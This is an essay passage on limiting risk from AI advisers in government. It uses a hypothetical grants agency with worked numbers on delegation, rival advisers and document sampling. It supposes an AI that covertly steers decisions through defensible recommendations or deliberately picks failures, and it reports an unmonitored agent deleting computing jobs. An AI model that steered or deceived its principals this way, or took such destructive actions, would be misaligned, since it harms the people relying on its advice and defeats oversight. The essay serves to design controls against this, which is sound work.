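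Sometimes the fault that causes a failure also hides it. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rate Anthropic's models worked without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the log showed no flags, whatever the contractors asked. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

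Government officials who stand between an AI and the public hide its failures when they correct its errors without reporting them. Suppose the grants agency's AI makes 100 serious errors a year. Officers fix 90 of them without telling anyone, and one in five of the applicants affected by the other ten complains, so the director hears of two errors. She would also hear of two if the AI made only ten errors and officers fixed none. If experienced officers then leave and their successors fix only half of the 100, complaints rise from two to ten, although the AI is no worse than before.

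Steering through defensible recommendations produces even fewer complaints. The library is unlikely to object to its grant, and a refused applicant who gets a reasonable explanation has few grounds for appeal.

### Giving the AI less room

If nobody can establish how far to trust the AI, the institution can limit the damage from misplaced trust. Economists treat this as a *delegation* problem, in which you decide how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than you do and may have different goals.

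Suppose the agency can afford 60 grants and has 100 applications, 50 from experienced organisations making small requests and 50 from new organisations with ambitious plans. In the past, 45 of every 50 projects like those in the first group succeeded, compared with 15 of every 50 like those in the second. Without the AI, the agency would fund the whole first group and ten applications chosen at random from the second, and expect 48 successes.

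Suppose the AI can tell exactly which projects will succeed, but the agency doesn't know whether the AI is on its side. In the worst case, the AI picks as many failures as it can.

| The AI's role | Successes if it helps | Successes if it does its worst | Chance that it helps needed to beat 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks only the ten from the weaker group | 55 | 45 | 30% |
| Picks 45 from the stronger group and 15 from the weaker | 60 | 40 | 40% |
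| Picks any 60 | 60 | 20 | 70% |

The last column comes from weighting the two results by their probabilities. In the second row, if p is the chance that the AI helps, the agency expects 60p + 40(1 − p) successes, which exceeds 48 when p is above 40%. The first role is the best choice when p is between 30% and 50%, and the second is best when p is above 50%.

Giving the AI complete freedom is never the best choice here. The second role produces as many successes as complete freedom if the AI helps and twice as many if it doesn't, because the agency holds the AI to what the agency's records already show. The AI can use its knowledge to choose within each group, but it can't persuade the agency that ambitious newcomers are the safer choice.

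This protection depends on the agency's records of past results. If newcomers have improved since those results were collected, fixed shares would make the agency refuse good projects, and dropping them might be worth the risk. The records also cover only projects the agency funded, and earlier AI advice may have influenced those choices. The worst case is deliberately harsh, since a model that merely favoured its vendor's partners would still pick some good projects.

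Rare decisions fit this approach badly, because nobody has results from 50 similar wars. They are also the decisions for which trust has to be greatest. If a steered decision would cost 1,000 times as much as good advice would gain, using the AI pays only if the chance that it helps exceeds

1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%.

A government can't use Anthropic's "very low" risk rating to determine whether its AI adviser meets that threshold. Anthropic doesn't give a number for the rating, which describes the risk of catastrophe rather than the probability that a model's advice is biased.

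A government can still limit the AI to the parts of a rare decision that somebody can check. In planning a military operation, a model could add up fuel requirements, translate intercepted messages or list every earlier report on a bridge, and officers could verify a sample of each. But officers would have no established data to help them catch a slanted answer about whether the enemy would back down, so people should form their own view on that before they read the model's.

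### Separate options, rival advisers and the original documents

An institution can put much more human work into each rare decision because it makes so few of them. A second reading of 10,000 grant files would occupy dozens of officers, while two analysts could prepare the paper on the agency's new criteria in a few weeks.

Analysts should write the question and the list of options before anyone asks the AI. The model can then criticise the options and add its own, and the paper that goes to the director should show who proposed each one. If she picks an option that came from the AI, she will know it and can ask why her analysts didn't think of it. The AI's option may just be better. The separation fails if the analysts quietly use a chatbot for their draft, which is easier to prevent with two people than with a whole agency.

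A second adviser can look for what the first one left out. One model might argue for the new software rule and another against it, each with its own search of the archive. If each has a 20% chance of missing a damaging evaluation, both will miss it in only 4% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 20% when a shared bias makes them overlook the same documents. A person whose job is to oppose the proposal is less likely to share that bias, though she may know the archive less well. However, a director with two opposing briefs can choose the one that suits her and claim to be following advice.

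Rival advisers are most useful when they produce something that others can verify. If the second adviser finds an evaluation showing that software projects overran their budgets, the director can read it herself, whereas if the two only offer opposing forecasts, she has to decide which model to trust.

For the same reason, decision-makers need the documents behind the summary, including those the AI did not select. Checking the citations will catch a false claim but not an omission. Suppose the AI set aside 200 documents on the new criteria, and five of them would have changed the director's mind. An analyst who reads 40 of the 200 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. If only one document matters, the chance is 20%, so it would be sensible to read all 200 for a decision that will govern thousands of grants.
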